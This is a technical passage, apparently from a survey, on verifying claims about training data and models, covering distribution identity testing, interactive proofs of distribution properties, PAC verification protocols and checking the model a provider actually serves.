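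### What repeated categories reveal

A claim about a whole distribution involves many numbers at once. The usual measure of a mismatch between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The maximum is over all events A, and the sum is over all individual outcomes i. If the seller leaves out the hardest 5% of cases, the distance is 0.05, because their share drops from 5% to zero.

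Identity testing means deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution is the same as a known one or at least ε away from it. Suppose the seller claims that the records fall evenly into N = 10,000 categories, such as combinations of age, region and diagnosis. The client draws 300 records. Most categories will be missing from the sample even if the claim is true, so a missing category doesn't disprove it. But the client can count the pairs of records that fall in the same category. There are 300 · 299/2 = 44,850 pairs, and each matches with probability 1/10,000 if the claim is true, so the client should find about 4.5 matches. If only half the categories occur, all equally often, each pair matches with probability 1/5,000, and the client should find about 9.

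The number of matches varies by chance, so a client that rejects the claim at seven or more matches will be wrong about 17% of the time if the claim is true and 21% of the time if only half the categories occur. With 600 records, the average number of matches rises to 18 if the claim is true and 36 if half the categories are missing, and a cut-off of 26 keeps both error rates below 5%. The client can therefore detect that half the categories are missing with far fewer records than it would need to list them. But with only 30 records, it would expect 0.04 matches if the claim is true and 0.09 if half the categories are missing, so it would almost always see none.

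The same count works for other distributions. Write the probability of category i as 1/N + e(i). The deviations e(i) add up to zero, and if the distribution is at distance ε from uniform, their absolute values add up to 2ε. Two samples then match with probability

Σ P(i)² = 1/N + Σ e(i)² ≥ (1 + 4ε²)/N

because the sum of squares is smallest when all the deviations have the same size, 2ε/N. With half the categories missing, ε is 1/2, and the probability doubles, as in the example.

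Among m samples there are about m²/2 pairs. A uniform distribution gives about m²/(2N) matches, and chance typically changes this number by about m/√(2N). A distance of ε adds at least 2ε²m²/N matches. The extra matches stand out from the chance variation only if m is at least of the order of

√N / ε²

A full proof also has to cover distributions for which the number of matches varies more. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) reports that a long series of papers established that this order is sufficient and necessary for testing uniformity. It also holds for any other known distribution, since the client can split the likelier categories. If one category has probability 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, the client can randomly assign each sample from the largest category to one of two halves, which gives four equally likely categories.

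Small distances take many samples to detect. For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, √N/ε² is 40,000, so a hospital with a few hundred cases could not use this test to find out that the hardest 5% are missing. A much smaller sample is enough if the hospital's radiologists can recognise a hard case. They can examine 59 random records from the dataset. If the hard cases had not been removed, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none.

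### Why detailed records defeat the test

Real records have far more than 10,000 possible values. With 100 yes-or-no features per patient, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, so testing whether they are all equally likely takes about 2⁵⁰ (1.1 × 10¹⁵) samples, or more than 130,000 for every person alive. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) note in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that no finite number of samples is enough for measurements that can take any value in a range.

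A more basic problem is that the total variation distance between a dataset and the population is close to 1 even if the seller sampled honestly. No two scans are exactly alike, so the event "this scan is in the dataset" has probability 1 for the seller's records and almost 0 for new patients. To make a useful comparison, the client has to use broad categories or consider fewer events.

### Looking only for differences that a simple rule can find

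Bun and colleagues limit the events. They choose a class F of simple yes-or-no rules and define the distance between P and Q as the largest difference that any of these rules can find:

dist_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|

If F contained every possible rule, this would be the total variation distance again. The paper's example is a set of patients with a certain disease, whose features might match those of the general population. The client looks for a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that picks out a subgroup with too many patients in it.

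The client uses samples to estimate how often each rule gives "yes" and compares the result with the claimed distribution. About d/ε² samples are enough, where d is the VC dimension of the class, meaning the size of the largest set of records that the rules can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. The client can use the same samples for all the rules, so the number of samples depends on d, not on the number of possible records.

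For example, about 1.3 million rules check three of the 100 features, such as "smokes, has diabetes and has not had surgery". By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,550 records are enough to estimate how often each rule holds, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 5 percentage points. The client can therefore detect any rule whose frequency is more than 10 points from the claimed value, using about 3,550 records instead of 2⁵⁰. The comparison is also unlikely to flag an honest seller, because the frequencies in a random sample of 200,000 patients would almost certainly all be within 1 point of those in the population.

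A client with only 300 cases could still run the test, but its estimates could be off by up to 17 points. It would do better to choose a few important rules in advance, since with ten rules the margin falls to 10 points.

A laptop can easily check 1.3 million rules on 3,550 records. For richer classes of rules, the search may take far too long even when the client has enough samples, and Bun and colleagues give fast algorithms for only some of these classes.

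The test cannot detect any difference that its rules cannot express. Suppose the trainer keeps only records with an even number of "yes" answers. Half of all possible records are then missing, so the total variation distance from uniform is 1/2. But any 99 of the 100 answers are still uniformly distributed, because the remaining answer can always make the total even. No rule that checks three features, or even 99, can therefore detect the difference.

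More realistically, the dataset could omit a kind of hard case that a radiologist can recognise in the image but that no recorded feature describes, and the test would miss this. The test also misses groups smaller than its margin, such as a few hundred poisoned documents among millions. A trainer that knows the rules could also invent records with the right frequencies. The client can make this harder by choosing some of its rules after the trainer has committed to the dataset.

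The client can also assume that the distribution has a simple shape, such as a probability density that is constant within each of a few intervals. Some tests for total variation distance then need few samples. But a dishonest trainer can choose data that break the assumption, so the client would have to justify it separately.

### Help from a trainer that knows the distribution

Some claims are hard to test with simple rules, such as a seller's claim that a dataset of a million documents contains at least 500,000 different ones. The number of different items is the size of the distribution's support. Entropy, a related quantity, measures how evenly the probability is spread. Herman and Rothblum report that estimating either quantity from samples alone takes about N/log N samples, which grows almost as fast as N.

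The trainer knows the answer, but the client doesn't trust the trainer. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) introduced interactive proofs for this situation. The client can draw samples from the distribution and exchange messages with a prover who knows the whole distribution. Completeness is the same as before, but soundness only requires the client to reject distributions that are at least ε away from every distribution with the claimed property.

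In Chiesa and Gur's simplest protocol, the prover sends a table of all N probabilities. The client checks that the table has the claimed property, which takes no samples, and then uses an identity test to check the table against the real distribution. About √N/ε² samples are therefore enough for any property, though the client has to read the whole table. For some properties, the table saves no samples. Chiesa and Gur prove that testing uniformity takes about √N samples however long the prover's proof is.

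Secret questions can save many more samples. Chiesa and Gur use them to check that no two consecutive whole numbers both occur in a distribution. The client draws about 1/ε samples, adds 1 to each with probability 1/2, and asks the prover for the original numbers. If only 3, 6 and 9 occur and the client sends 7, the original must have been 6. But if 6 and 7 both occur, the prover has to guess which one the client drew. The number of samples doesn't depend on N, while a client without a prover would need about √N.

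This works only because the client keeps its coin tosses secret. If the client can send only random bits that the prover sees, the number of samples multiplied by the amount of communication must be at least about the number of samples the client would need alone.

A prover can use the same idea to show that a distribution is far from uniform. The client secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send a sample from the real distribution or from the uniform one, then asks the prover which it was. If the real distribution covers only half the categories, the prover can answer correctly 75% of the time. If the real distribution is uniform, the prover can only guess. A few rounds are enough to tell these cases apart. But sellers usually want to prove that their data are varied, and Herman and Rothblum prove that this takes at least about √N samples, however much the parties communicate. Until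 the client sees the same item twice, its samples look the same whether the distribution contains many different items or somewhat fewer.

They also show that two messages and about √N samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to verify support size, entropy or distance from uniform. For a million documents, √N is 1,000, while N/log N is about 72,000. These figures show roughly how the number of samples grows, not the exact number needed. The method covers every property that depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which item has which probability.

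### A protocol that commits to the probabilities

The table in Chiesa and Gur's protocol may be too long to send or check. In *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, Herman and Rothblum (2024) replace it with a commitment:

1. The client chooses a hash function. The trainer builds a kind of Merkle tree in which every leaf holds the probability of one category and every node above holds the sum of the two below. It sends the root, which must have probability 1.
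2. The client draws about √N/ε² samples from the real distribution and asks the trainer to open the committed probability of each.
3. The client draws random numbers between 0 and 1. For each, the trainer opens the first category at which the running total of the probabilities reaches that number. This gives the client samples from the committed table.
4. The client uses the answers to run an identity test. If the test passes, the table is close to the real distribution.
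5. The trainer proves that the committed table has the claimed property, using an interactive argument in which the client reads only a few entries.

Suppose there are four categories, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The nodes above them hold the sums 0.7 and 0.3. To open the third category, the trainer sends its probability, 0.2, its neighbour's, 0.1, and the node values 0.3 and 0.7, along with the hashes. The client checks that 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and that 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. It can also see that the running total goes from 0.7 to 0.9 at this category, so a random number of 0.75 selects that category. Without the tree, the trainer could invent a convenient probability for each of the client's samples, and nothing would ensure that the probabilities added up to 1.

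To estimate entropy in the last step, the client only has to average log₂(1/Q(i)) over the samples from step 3, where Q(i) is the committed probability of category i. In the example, the average is about 1.85 bits. Averaging 1/Q(i) instead gives the number of categories, 4.

The protocol covers any property that a computer can check in polynomial time when given the full table. It takes four messages, and the number of samples, the amount of communication and the client's work all grow roughly as √N/ε². It assumes that the trainer cannot find hash collisions, which would let it change its table after seeing the client's samples. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (2024) needs no cryptographic assumption for properties that shallow circuits can check, but its client needs more than N^0.9 samples.

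For moderate N, a client may not need the tree. A table of a million probabilities takes up about 8 megabytes, which is easy to send and, for most properties, easy to check.

Even √N is unmanageable for detailed records, since it is 2⁵⁰ for 100-bit records. But Herman and Rothblum show that N can be the number of records that occur in the data rather than the number of possible records. For a dataset of 200,000 scans, √N is then about 450, however large the image files are.

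### How much the honest trainer has to know

In these protocols, the honest trainer needs at least about N samples to build an accurate table. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) shows that this is unavoidable for several natural properties. One is being uniform over some unknown subset of the N categories, which a client can test alone with about N^(2/3) samples. In any proof system for this property, either the client still draws about that many samples or the honest trainer draws a number proportional to N. The result also covers arguments that rely on cryptography.

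The proof shows that a trainer with too few samples can give the client little help. At most, it could send the client all its samples. If those samples cover only a small part of the distribution, the client could make up a similar message itself, with the right pattern of repeats and random labels, and run the protocol without a trainer. The client would then be testing the property alone, so it needs as many samples as a client without a trainer.

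How serious this is depends on where the distribution comes from. A trainer making a claim about its own committed dataset has every record, so it can easily build the table. But if the claim is about all the patients of twenty hospitals, the trainer might have enough data to be confident that it is true and still be unable to prove it to a client with fewer samples.

The result doesn't cover every claim. *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) presents properties for which both parties can use fewer samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) changes the task to proving that distributions are far apart, which takes the client only a constant number of samples. For most clients, though, asking for a few proportions, as in the protocol of Couteau and colleagues, is probably more useful than asking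 for a proof about a whole distribution.

### Protecting the client's own samples

The hospital's fresh cases are patient records, and some of these protocols reveal them. In the protocol with the tree, the client reveals the category of every sample when it asks for that category's probability. Even the final verdict could reveal something about a patient, because it could depend on that one patient's record.

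*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) studies what the client can verify under differential privacy. This standard requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^γ, apart from a tiny probability δ. A smaller γ means stronger privacy.

If the client sends only random bits, its messages contain no information about its samples, so it only has to keep the verdict private. A general method does this with at most about 1/γ times as many samples. *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a protocol in which the client sends only random bits, for checking quantities such as entropy. It takes about N^(2/3) samples, compared with √N when the client can ask secret questions. Du and colleagues adapt this protocol to keep the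 verdict private with fewer extra samples than the general method would need.

Strong privacy removes the advantage of secret questions. Du and colleagues show that, with s samples and γ around 1/√s or less, any private protocol with one question and one answer can be converted into one that uses about the same number of samples and in which the client sends only random bits. If the client's question hardly depends on which samples it drew, the trainer can largely predict the question from the distribution.

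Secret questions still help when γ is at least about log s. But for 10,000 samples, a γ that large lets one patient's record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 10,000, which is hardly any protection. A hospital that needs real privacy should therefore ask the trainer for the whole table and run the identity test privately on its own machines. In November 2026, Du and colleagues withdrew earlier claims about private interactive arguments because of an error, so a private version of the more efficient protocols remains an open problem.

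## Checking that the model is close to the best for the distribution

Suppose the hospital finds nothing wrong with the data or the training run, then tries the model on its own patients, and it mislabels 15% of them. That may be an excellent result if the disease is hard to see on a scan, but it is a poor one if another model of the same kind would mislabel only 5%. The hospital can measure this model's error rate, but not the lowest error rate a model of its kind could achieve.

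PAC verification lets the client check, with the trainer's help, whether the model is close to the best for the distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of the standard theory of learning from random examples.

### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a class H of models, such as all decision trees up to some size, and an unknown distribution of labelled cases. As before, L(h) is the probability that model h mislabels a random case, and L(H) is the lowest error in the class. The client and the trainer exchange messages, and the client then outputs either a model h or "reject". The protocol has to meet two requirements for every distribution and every choice of ε and δ:

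- Completeness: if the trainer follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the client outputs a model with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the trainer does, the client outputs a model with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

Soundness has to hold even if the trainer has unlimited computing power, but the client and the honest trainer must be able to do their parts in polynomial time. Some protocols guarantee only L(h) ≤ 2 · L(H) + ε, so a model with 20% error can pass when the best model in the class has 10% error.

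PAC verification uses the client's fresh cases to check only the quality claim, so it does not establish which data the trainer used.

The honest trainer has to prove something about the client's distribution, so it too needs cases from that distribution. A seller with data from twenty hospitals may be unable to prove anything about patients at another hospital. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what a trainer can prove when its data and the client's come from different distributions.

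### When a perfect model exists

The task is easy if the client knows that some model in the class makes no errors. L(H) is then 0, and the client only has to check that the trainer's model has an error below ε. For example, if the model makes no mistakes on 29 fresh cases, the client can be 95% confident that its error is below 10%. The number of cases needed does not depend on how rich the class is. Learning a model with error below ε takes at least about d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so the client's saving grows without limit as d increases.

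Real data rarely allow a perfect model, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes and experts disagree about labels. The client then needs evidence that every model in the class makes many mistakes, including those nobody has trained.

### A certificate for one threshold

For some classes, the trainer can supply this evidence in a short message, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate of loss. Their simplest example is the class of increasing thresholds. Suppose each rule in the class calls a patient sick if a blood measurement reaches some cut-off, and healthy otherwise. The trainer sends a rule, and the client measures its error at 0.15. The trainer also names two levels, a and b, with a no higher than b, and claims that

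- sick patients with a measurement below a make up 0.12 of all patients;
- healthy patients with a measurement of b or more also make up 0.12.

If a rule's cut-off is below a, it calls everyone from b upwards sick and so misclassifies all the healthy patients in that range. If its cut-off is a or higher, it calls everyone below a healthy and so misclassifies all the sick patients there. Every rule in the class therefore has an error of at least 0.12, and the trainer's rule is within 0.03 of the best.

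The client has to check only the two claimed shares and the rule's error. About 24,000 fresh cases are enough to estimate all three to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. If the estimates are 12%, 12% and 15%, the best rule has an error of at least 11% and the trainer's rule at most 16%, so the trainer's rule is at most 5 percentage points worse than the best. The client doesn't need to know how the trainer chose a and b, because a bad choice only weakens the trainer's case.

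An honest trainer may be unable to prove how good its model is. Suppose that, of 100 patients ordered by their measurement, the first 12 are sick, the next 3 healthy, the next 73 sick and the last 12 healthy. The rule that calls everyone sick makes 15 mistakes, and no other cut-off makes fewer. But the best certificate uses the first 12 sick patients and the last 12 healthy ones, so the trainer can prove only that every rule makes at least 12 mistakes.

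The shortfall can be larger. If a coin toss decides whether each patient is sick, every rule has an error of 0.5. The sick patients in the lower half and the healthy ones in the upper half each make up 0.25 of the total, so the best choice of a and b certifies a minimum error of only 0.25. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the trainer can always certify at least half the true minimum. The protocol therefore has to accept models with up to about twice the certified error, which gives the weaker guarantee with the factor of 2.

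### Many thresholds

For one threshold, the protocol doesn't reduce the number of samples the client needs, because the client could learn a good threshold from about as many samples as it needs to check the certificate. The protocol helps when the class has many thresholds. Suppose patients are divided into d groups, for example by age, sex and type of scanner, and each group has its own threshold. This class has VC dimension d, and learning it takes about d/ε² samples.

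A certificate now lists two levels and a weight for every group, and the weights add up to a lower bound on the error of every model. To check all the weights one by one, the client would need at least about d samples. It can instead treat the certificate as a claim about a single distribution. Each group has a region of sick patients below its lower level and a region of healthy patients above its upper level, which makes 2d categories, and everyone else goes into one more. The certificate gives the probability of each category, and an identity test can check the whole list with about √d samples:

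1. The trainer sends a model and a certificate with total weight ℓ.
2. The client estimates the model's error with about 1/ε² fresh cases, and rejects if it is more than 2ℓ plus a small margin.
3. The client sorts further fresh cases into the 2d + 1 categories, runs the identity test, and rejects if the test fails.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the saving comes from the trainer's help. A client working alone needs about d/log d samples even to learn a model whose error is at most twice the lowest, or to tell whether the lowest error is small or large.

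The client's number of samples also grows as 1/ε⁶, so when ε = 0.1, d must be above about 10⁸ for the client to need fewer samples to check a model than to learn one itself. The honest trainer needs about d³/ε⁴ samples, far more than it needs to train the model, because it must get every weight in the certificate almost exactly right.

### Removing the factor of 2

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) gives a better protocol for a similar class. Each case has a single measurement between 0 and 1, and a model classifies a case as "sick" if the measurement falls in any of d chosen intervals.

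1. The trainer divides the range from 0 to 1 into k = 12d/ε cells, each containing an equal share of its samples. It sends the client the boundaries and, for each cell, the share of all cases that fall there and are sick, and the share that fall there and are healthy.
2. The client checks that the two shares in every cell add up to 1/k.
3. The client sorts its fresh cases by cell and label, and uses an identity test to compare them with the table.
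4. If the test passes, the client searches the table for the union of d intervals with the lowest error, and outputs it.

Rounding each case to its cell loses little detail. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the table has 12,000 cells. A union of 100 intervals has 200 end points, which fall in at most 200 cells, containing 1.7% of the cases. Within each of the other cells, the model gives every case the same answer, so rounding changes nothing. Every model's error on the table is therefore close to its real error, and the model with the lowest error on the table has a real error within ε of the best in the class, without the factor of 2.

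The client needs about √d/ε^2.5 samples. It doesn't need a model from the trainer because it computes one from the table. A buyer who already has a model can compare that model's measured error with the lowest error on the table.

The client needs fewer fresh cases but saves no computing, because it has to read the whole table and search it for the best model. For a million intervals and ε = 0.1, the table has 120 million cells, about the number of samples needed to learn the model from scratch. The method therefore helps a hospital that is short of patients more than one that is short of computing power.

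### Questions whose answers the client already knows

In these protocols, the trainer and the client both see random examples, but the client sees fewer. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a protocol in which the client gets only random examples, while the trainer can make membership queries, which give it the label of any input it chooses.

Each case in this setting has n yes-or-no features, every combination of features is equally likely, and a function f gives each combination the label 1 or −1. The protocol relies on parities. A parity χ_T looks at a set T of features and gives 1 if the number of "yes" answers among them is even, and −1 if it is odd. Any function is a weighted sum of parities:

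f(x) = Σ f̂(T) · χ_T(x)

The weight f̂(T) is the average of f(x) · χ_T(x) over all inputs. If f agrees with a parity on 75% of inputs, that parity's weight is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The protocol covers functions that have only a few nonzero weights, including small decision trees.

The client can estimate the weight of any one parity to within 0.1 from about 740 random examples, but 100 features give 2¹⁰⁰ parities, too many to try. The trainer could name the important ones. If it also named an unimportant one, the client would find that parity's weight close to zero and drop it. But if the trainer left out an important one, the client would unknowingly settle for a worse model.

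To prevent this, the client searches for the important parities itself, using an algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989. Flipping one feature changes a parity's value only if the feature belongs to the set T. If f were exactly a parity, the client could find T by comparing the labels of an input before and after flipping each feature. When f only resembles a parity, a single comparison may mislead, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many related inputs. It needs labels for inputs of its own choosing, which only the trainer can get. The client therefore asks the trainer for them, and plants some questions whose answers it already knows:

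1. The client takes m random examples, secretly picks one feature, and flips that feature in all of them.
2. It forms all the combinations of these m altered inputs, where combining two inputs means marking the features on which they differ. It describes the resulting set to the trainer in a way that does not reveal which m inputs it started from.
3. For every input in the set and every feature, the trainer flips that feature and sends the label of the result.
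4. Flipping the secret feature a second time restores the client's original examples. The client therefore knows m of the answers, and rejects if any of them is wrong.
5. If they are all right, the client uses the answers to run the algorithm, which gives a list of candidate parities.
6. The client repeats these steps with new examples, merges the lists, estimates the weight of every candidate from random examples, and builds its model from the important ones.

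The trainer cannot tell which questions are planted. Let τ be the smallest weight that the client considers important. If the trainer lies in at most a fraction τ/4 of its answers for each feature, the majority vote still works, and each round finds all the important parities with probability at least 1/2. If it lies more often about some feature, the client has picked that feature with probability 1/n, and then notices a lie with probability at least τ/4. Each such round therefore catches the trainer with probability at least τ/(4n), and the client runs enough rounds that the trainer is unlikely to avoid detection.

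With 100 features, τ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formulas of Goldwasser and colleagues give 16 examples per round and about 3,500 rounds. The client uses about 55,000 random examples to find the candidates, but the trainer has to supply about 6.6 million labels per round, or about 23 billion in total. The trainer could do this if a computer program produced the labels, but not if each label required examining a patient. The protocol also assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which isn't true of real patients, so it doesn't apply to the hospital.

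The result is still important for theory, because researchers widely believe that no client could learn this class efficiently from random examples alone. If a parity fits every example, each example gives a linear equation, and the client can solve about n of them to find the parity. If some of the labels are wrong, solving the equations combines the errors until the answer is useless. The unproven "learning parity with noise" assumption is that no efficient algorithm can overcome this. A client that could try all 2ⁿ parities would need fairly few examples, so the obstacle is computing time.

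### Hiding one known answer among many questions

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of examples the client needs so that it no longer grows with the number of features. The client randomly divides the parities into groups, so that important ones are unlikely to share a group. It can estimate the largest weight in each group without knowing which parity has it. The trainer names the important parities, and the client checks that their weights match the estimates.

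These estimates again require labels for inputs that the client chooses, say Q of them. Each input looks completely random on its own, although the inputs are related to one another. The client can therefore start with a random example whose label it knows, put it at a random place in the list, and construct the other inputs around it. A trainer that falsifies one answer is caught with probability 1/Q, so the client repeats the process about Q times. It uses at most about Q² examples in all.

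The client needs the same number of examples to find the single most important parity to within a small fixed error, whether there are 100 features or a million. The same method works for functions that depend on only k of the features, such as one that predicts a disease from 3 of 20,000 genes. The number of examples then grows as 2ᵏ, regardless of the total number of features.

Gur and colleagues also give a protocol for AC⁰[2], a class of shallow circuits that nobody knew how to learn from random examples alone, even when a perfect circuit exists. However, the protocol only guarantees an error within a factor of the best error, and this factor grows slowly with n. The number of examples it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

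### The smallest number of samples a client can use

Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the client needs at least about √d samples, whatever the trainer does to help. Their argument compares two situations in which the cases come at random from d points that the class can label in every possible way.

In one situation, a new coin toss decides a point's label each time the point is drawn. Every model then has an error of 1/2, so the client should accept a model with that error. In the other, a single coin toss fixed each point's label in advance. Some model in the class is then perfect, so the client should reject any model that is much worse. But a dishonest trainer in the second situation can behave as if it were in the first. The client can detect this only by drawing the same point at least twice, because repeated draws always have the same label in the second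 situation and often have different labels in the first. With a million points, the client needs about 1,180 draws for an even chance of a repeat.

The published proof in the 2022 version fixes the margin at ε = 1/3. Shafer gives a stronger form, in which the client needs at least about √d/ε² samples. For d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the figures are:

| Task | Samples | For d = 10⁶, ε = 0.1 |
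|---|---|---|
| Learning without a trainer | d/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Verifying, lower bound for every class | √d/ε² | 10⁵ |
| Verifying d intervals: client | √d/ε^2.5 | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Verifying d intervals: honest trainer | d²/ε⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Verifying d thresholds, within a factor of 2: client | √d/ε⁶ | 10⁹ |

The interval protocol comes close to the lower bound, and the client needs about 300 times fewer samples than it would need to learn the model itself. But the honest trainer needs 100 million times as many samples as it would need to learn the model, so at this size nobody could carry out the trainer's part. The lower bound also limits what a small client can verify. With ε = 0.1 and 300 fresh cases, √d can be at most about 3, so the hospital could use PAC verification only for classes with a VC dimension of at most about 9.

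For some classes, even the saving from d to √d is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class on 2d² points, where each model says "sick" for half the points and "healthy" for the other half. Suppose all the patients are sick and come from the same half of the points. The model that says "sick" for exactly that half is perfect. A client with far fewer than d samples will probably see no point twice, so it cannot tell whether the patients come from that half, from another half, or from all the points. It would have to accept the same model in each case, although no model is good in all of them. Verification therefore takes at least about d samples, while learning takes about d log d. The proof assumes the client must output a model from the class, and it holds no matter how much the trainer knows about the distribution.

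### Large neural networks

None of these protocols can be used on a large neural network. They cover thresholds, intervals, parities and other classes whose simple structure lets a trainer prove something about every model in the class at once. Nobody knows the lowest error that a given network design could reach on real data, so even an honest trainer couldn't prove that its model comes close to it.

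The lower bound is also high for networks, because their VC dimension is usually at least about as large as their number of weights. For a classifier with 124 million weights, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, the bound with ε = 0.1 is about 1.1 million fresh labelled cases, which is more than most clients have. A protocol that achieved this bound would still need far fewer cases than the 12 billion that the theory gives for learning. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

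Mutreja and Shafer propose a target that fits practice better. Many algorithms that people use do not provably get close to the best model in any class, but the results are good enough. The client can then ask for a model about as good as a particular algorithm A would produce on average:

L(h) ≤ E[L(A)] + ε

Their protocol covers algorithms that use the data only to find what proportion of cases have some property. The client runs the algorithm itself, sends the trainer each batch of questions about these proportions, and checks the answers with an identity test. If the questions in a batch divide the cases into s regions, the test needs about √s/η² samples, where η is the precision the algorithm needs. Ten yes-or-no questions create at most 1,024 regions, so √s is at most 32. Gradient descent also uses averages over the data, but for a neural network the questions would probably divide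 the cases so finely that the test saved nothing.

### Fewer labels, with an unlimited trainer

The lower bound relies on a situation where the same input can have different labels. Gur and colleagues show that if a function fixes the label of each input, and the honest trainer has unlimited computing power, the client needs very few labelled cases:

1. The client draws about d/ε² unlabelled cases and sends them to the trainer, together with some cases whose labels it knows.
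2. The trainer labels all the cases, and the client rejects if it finds a wrong label among those it knows.
3. The trainer sends the model from the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled cases.
4. The trainer proves that no other model in the class does noticeably better on these cases, using the interactive proof for circuits that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed.

A few false labels do limited harm. If the trainer falsifies 2.5% of them, each model's measured error changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between two models' errors changes by at most 5. As in Couteau and colleagues' protocol for counting records, the client can catch larger falsifications with only about 1/ε known labels, however large d is. This is useful if unlabelled scans are cheap and a radiologist's time is expensive, but the client still has to collect as many scans as it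 would need for learning.

The circuit in the last step runs every model in the class on every case. A neural network whose weights have a fixed number of digits belongs to a finite class, so the theorem formally covers it. But a network with 1,000 16-bit weights has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the honest trainer would have to compare all of them.

Goldwasser and colleagues described a version that an ordinary trainer could carry out. The trainer only labels the cases, and the client checks some of the labels and then finds the best model itself. This saves the client most of the labelling, but the client still has to do all the training.

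### The connection with distribution testing

Bun and colleagues show that PAC verification is closely related to testing a distribution against a class of simple rules. Each model h defines one such rule, "h gets this labelled case wrong". Suppose the trainer describes the whole distribution, and the description is accurate to within ε/2 on how often each rule holds. Then the model with the lowest error on the description has a real error within ε of the best model's. The client therefore only has to test the description against these rules.

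Bun and colleagues use this approach to verify models that pick out up to k separate boxes in several dimensions, such as ranges of age, weight and blood pressure, for any distribution of patients. The approach saves samples only when the client has a good test for the rules. The obvious test, which estimates how often each rule holds, needs about d/ε² samples, no fewer than learning needs.

They also prove a result in the other direction, for a version of PAC verification where the client may also reject because the cases don't follow an assumed distribution. Any protocol for this version can serve as an identity test for certain distributions, so a class that is hard to test is also hard to verify. If the models in a class can fit coin-toss labels on m random cases noticeably better than chance, an identity test against the class takes at least about √m samples, again because the tester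 has to wait for repeats.

### Two trainers who compete

A client with two trainers, at least one of them honest, can use a method related to refereed delegation of training. *Refereed Learning* considers a client choosing the better of two models. Its motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may require making the proteins and examining them under an electron microscope, so the client wants to do as few experiments as possible.

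In the simplest protocol, the client has to find out at most one answer itself. It draws random proteins and asks both trainers for the true answers and the two models' predictions. If the trainers agree on everything, the client uses their answers, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, the client picks one disagreement and finds out the truth itself. It then knows which trainer lied and uses the other's answers. With about 1/η² random proteins, the client can choose a model whose error is at most η above the other's.

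Comparing two models on random cases takes too many draws if both are very accurate. Suppose one model is wrong on 2 cases in a million and the other on 4 different ones. They disagree on only 6 cases in a million, so the client would have to draw about 170,000 cases to find one that helps it choose. But the better model is right in two-thirds of the cases where they disagree. If the client could draw 25 of those cases at random, it would pick the better model about 96% of the time.

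*Refereed Learning* therefore gives a method for drawing random cases from a rare set. Each trainer checks the other's claims about how many such cases there are and where they lie. For yes-or-no labels and equally likely inputs, the client can choose a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times the better model's error, still with a single experiment. With only one trainer, the client would need the true label for almost every possible input. For general distributions and measures of error, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

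The client has to know the distribution and be able to get the true answer for any input it chooses. If it has only random labelled cases, it needs at least 1/η of them to achieve a margin of η. The protocol may also be infeasible for an honest trainer, because finding the rare cases where two models disagree can take exponential time, even with full access to both. The paper shows that a general protocol without this limitation would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are exponentially hard.

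This kind of contest shows which of two models is better, but not whether either is close to the best. A seller could easily win against a weak model it supplied itself, so the client needs the other model to come from a rival who wants to win.

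## Checking the model that is actually in use

A certificate about training or quality applies to one set of weights. If the hospital installs the model on its own machines, it can easily check that it received those weights. If the hospital instead sends scans to the seller's server, the seller could get the certificate for one model and use a different one to produce the diagnoses.

### When the client has the weights

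The client hashes the file and compares the result with the commitment in the certificate. This takes seconds, even for a model with billions of weights. If the trainer mixed a random string into the commitment to keep the weights secret, it must also give the client that string.

Companies often change a model after training it, and the certificate doesn't cover the altered copy. Two kinds of change are common:

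- **Compression** usually means rounding the weights, for example from 16 bits to 8 or 4, so that the model runs faster. An auditor who has the certified weights can repeat the rounding and compare hashes. This takes little work if the trainer has published the exact rounding rule.
- **Fine-tuning** adds new data. The trainer can prove the extra training steps separately, with the certified weights as the starting point, which costs far less than proving the original run. Without such a proof, the client knows nothing about the added data.

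Changing the model also invalidates earlier measurements of its performance. Couteau and colleagues point out that their certificates apply only to the exact model the parties tested.

### Proving each answer

A client who receives only a model's answers can't hash its weights. *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal by Song (2026), lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers or dropping the earlier part of a conversation. The provider could also keep the certified weights but change the hidden instructions the model receives before each question, so the client has to check more than the weights.

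With a cryptographic proof, the server shows that its answer y satisfies

y = F(W, x, r)

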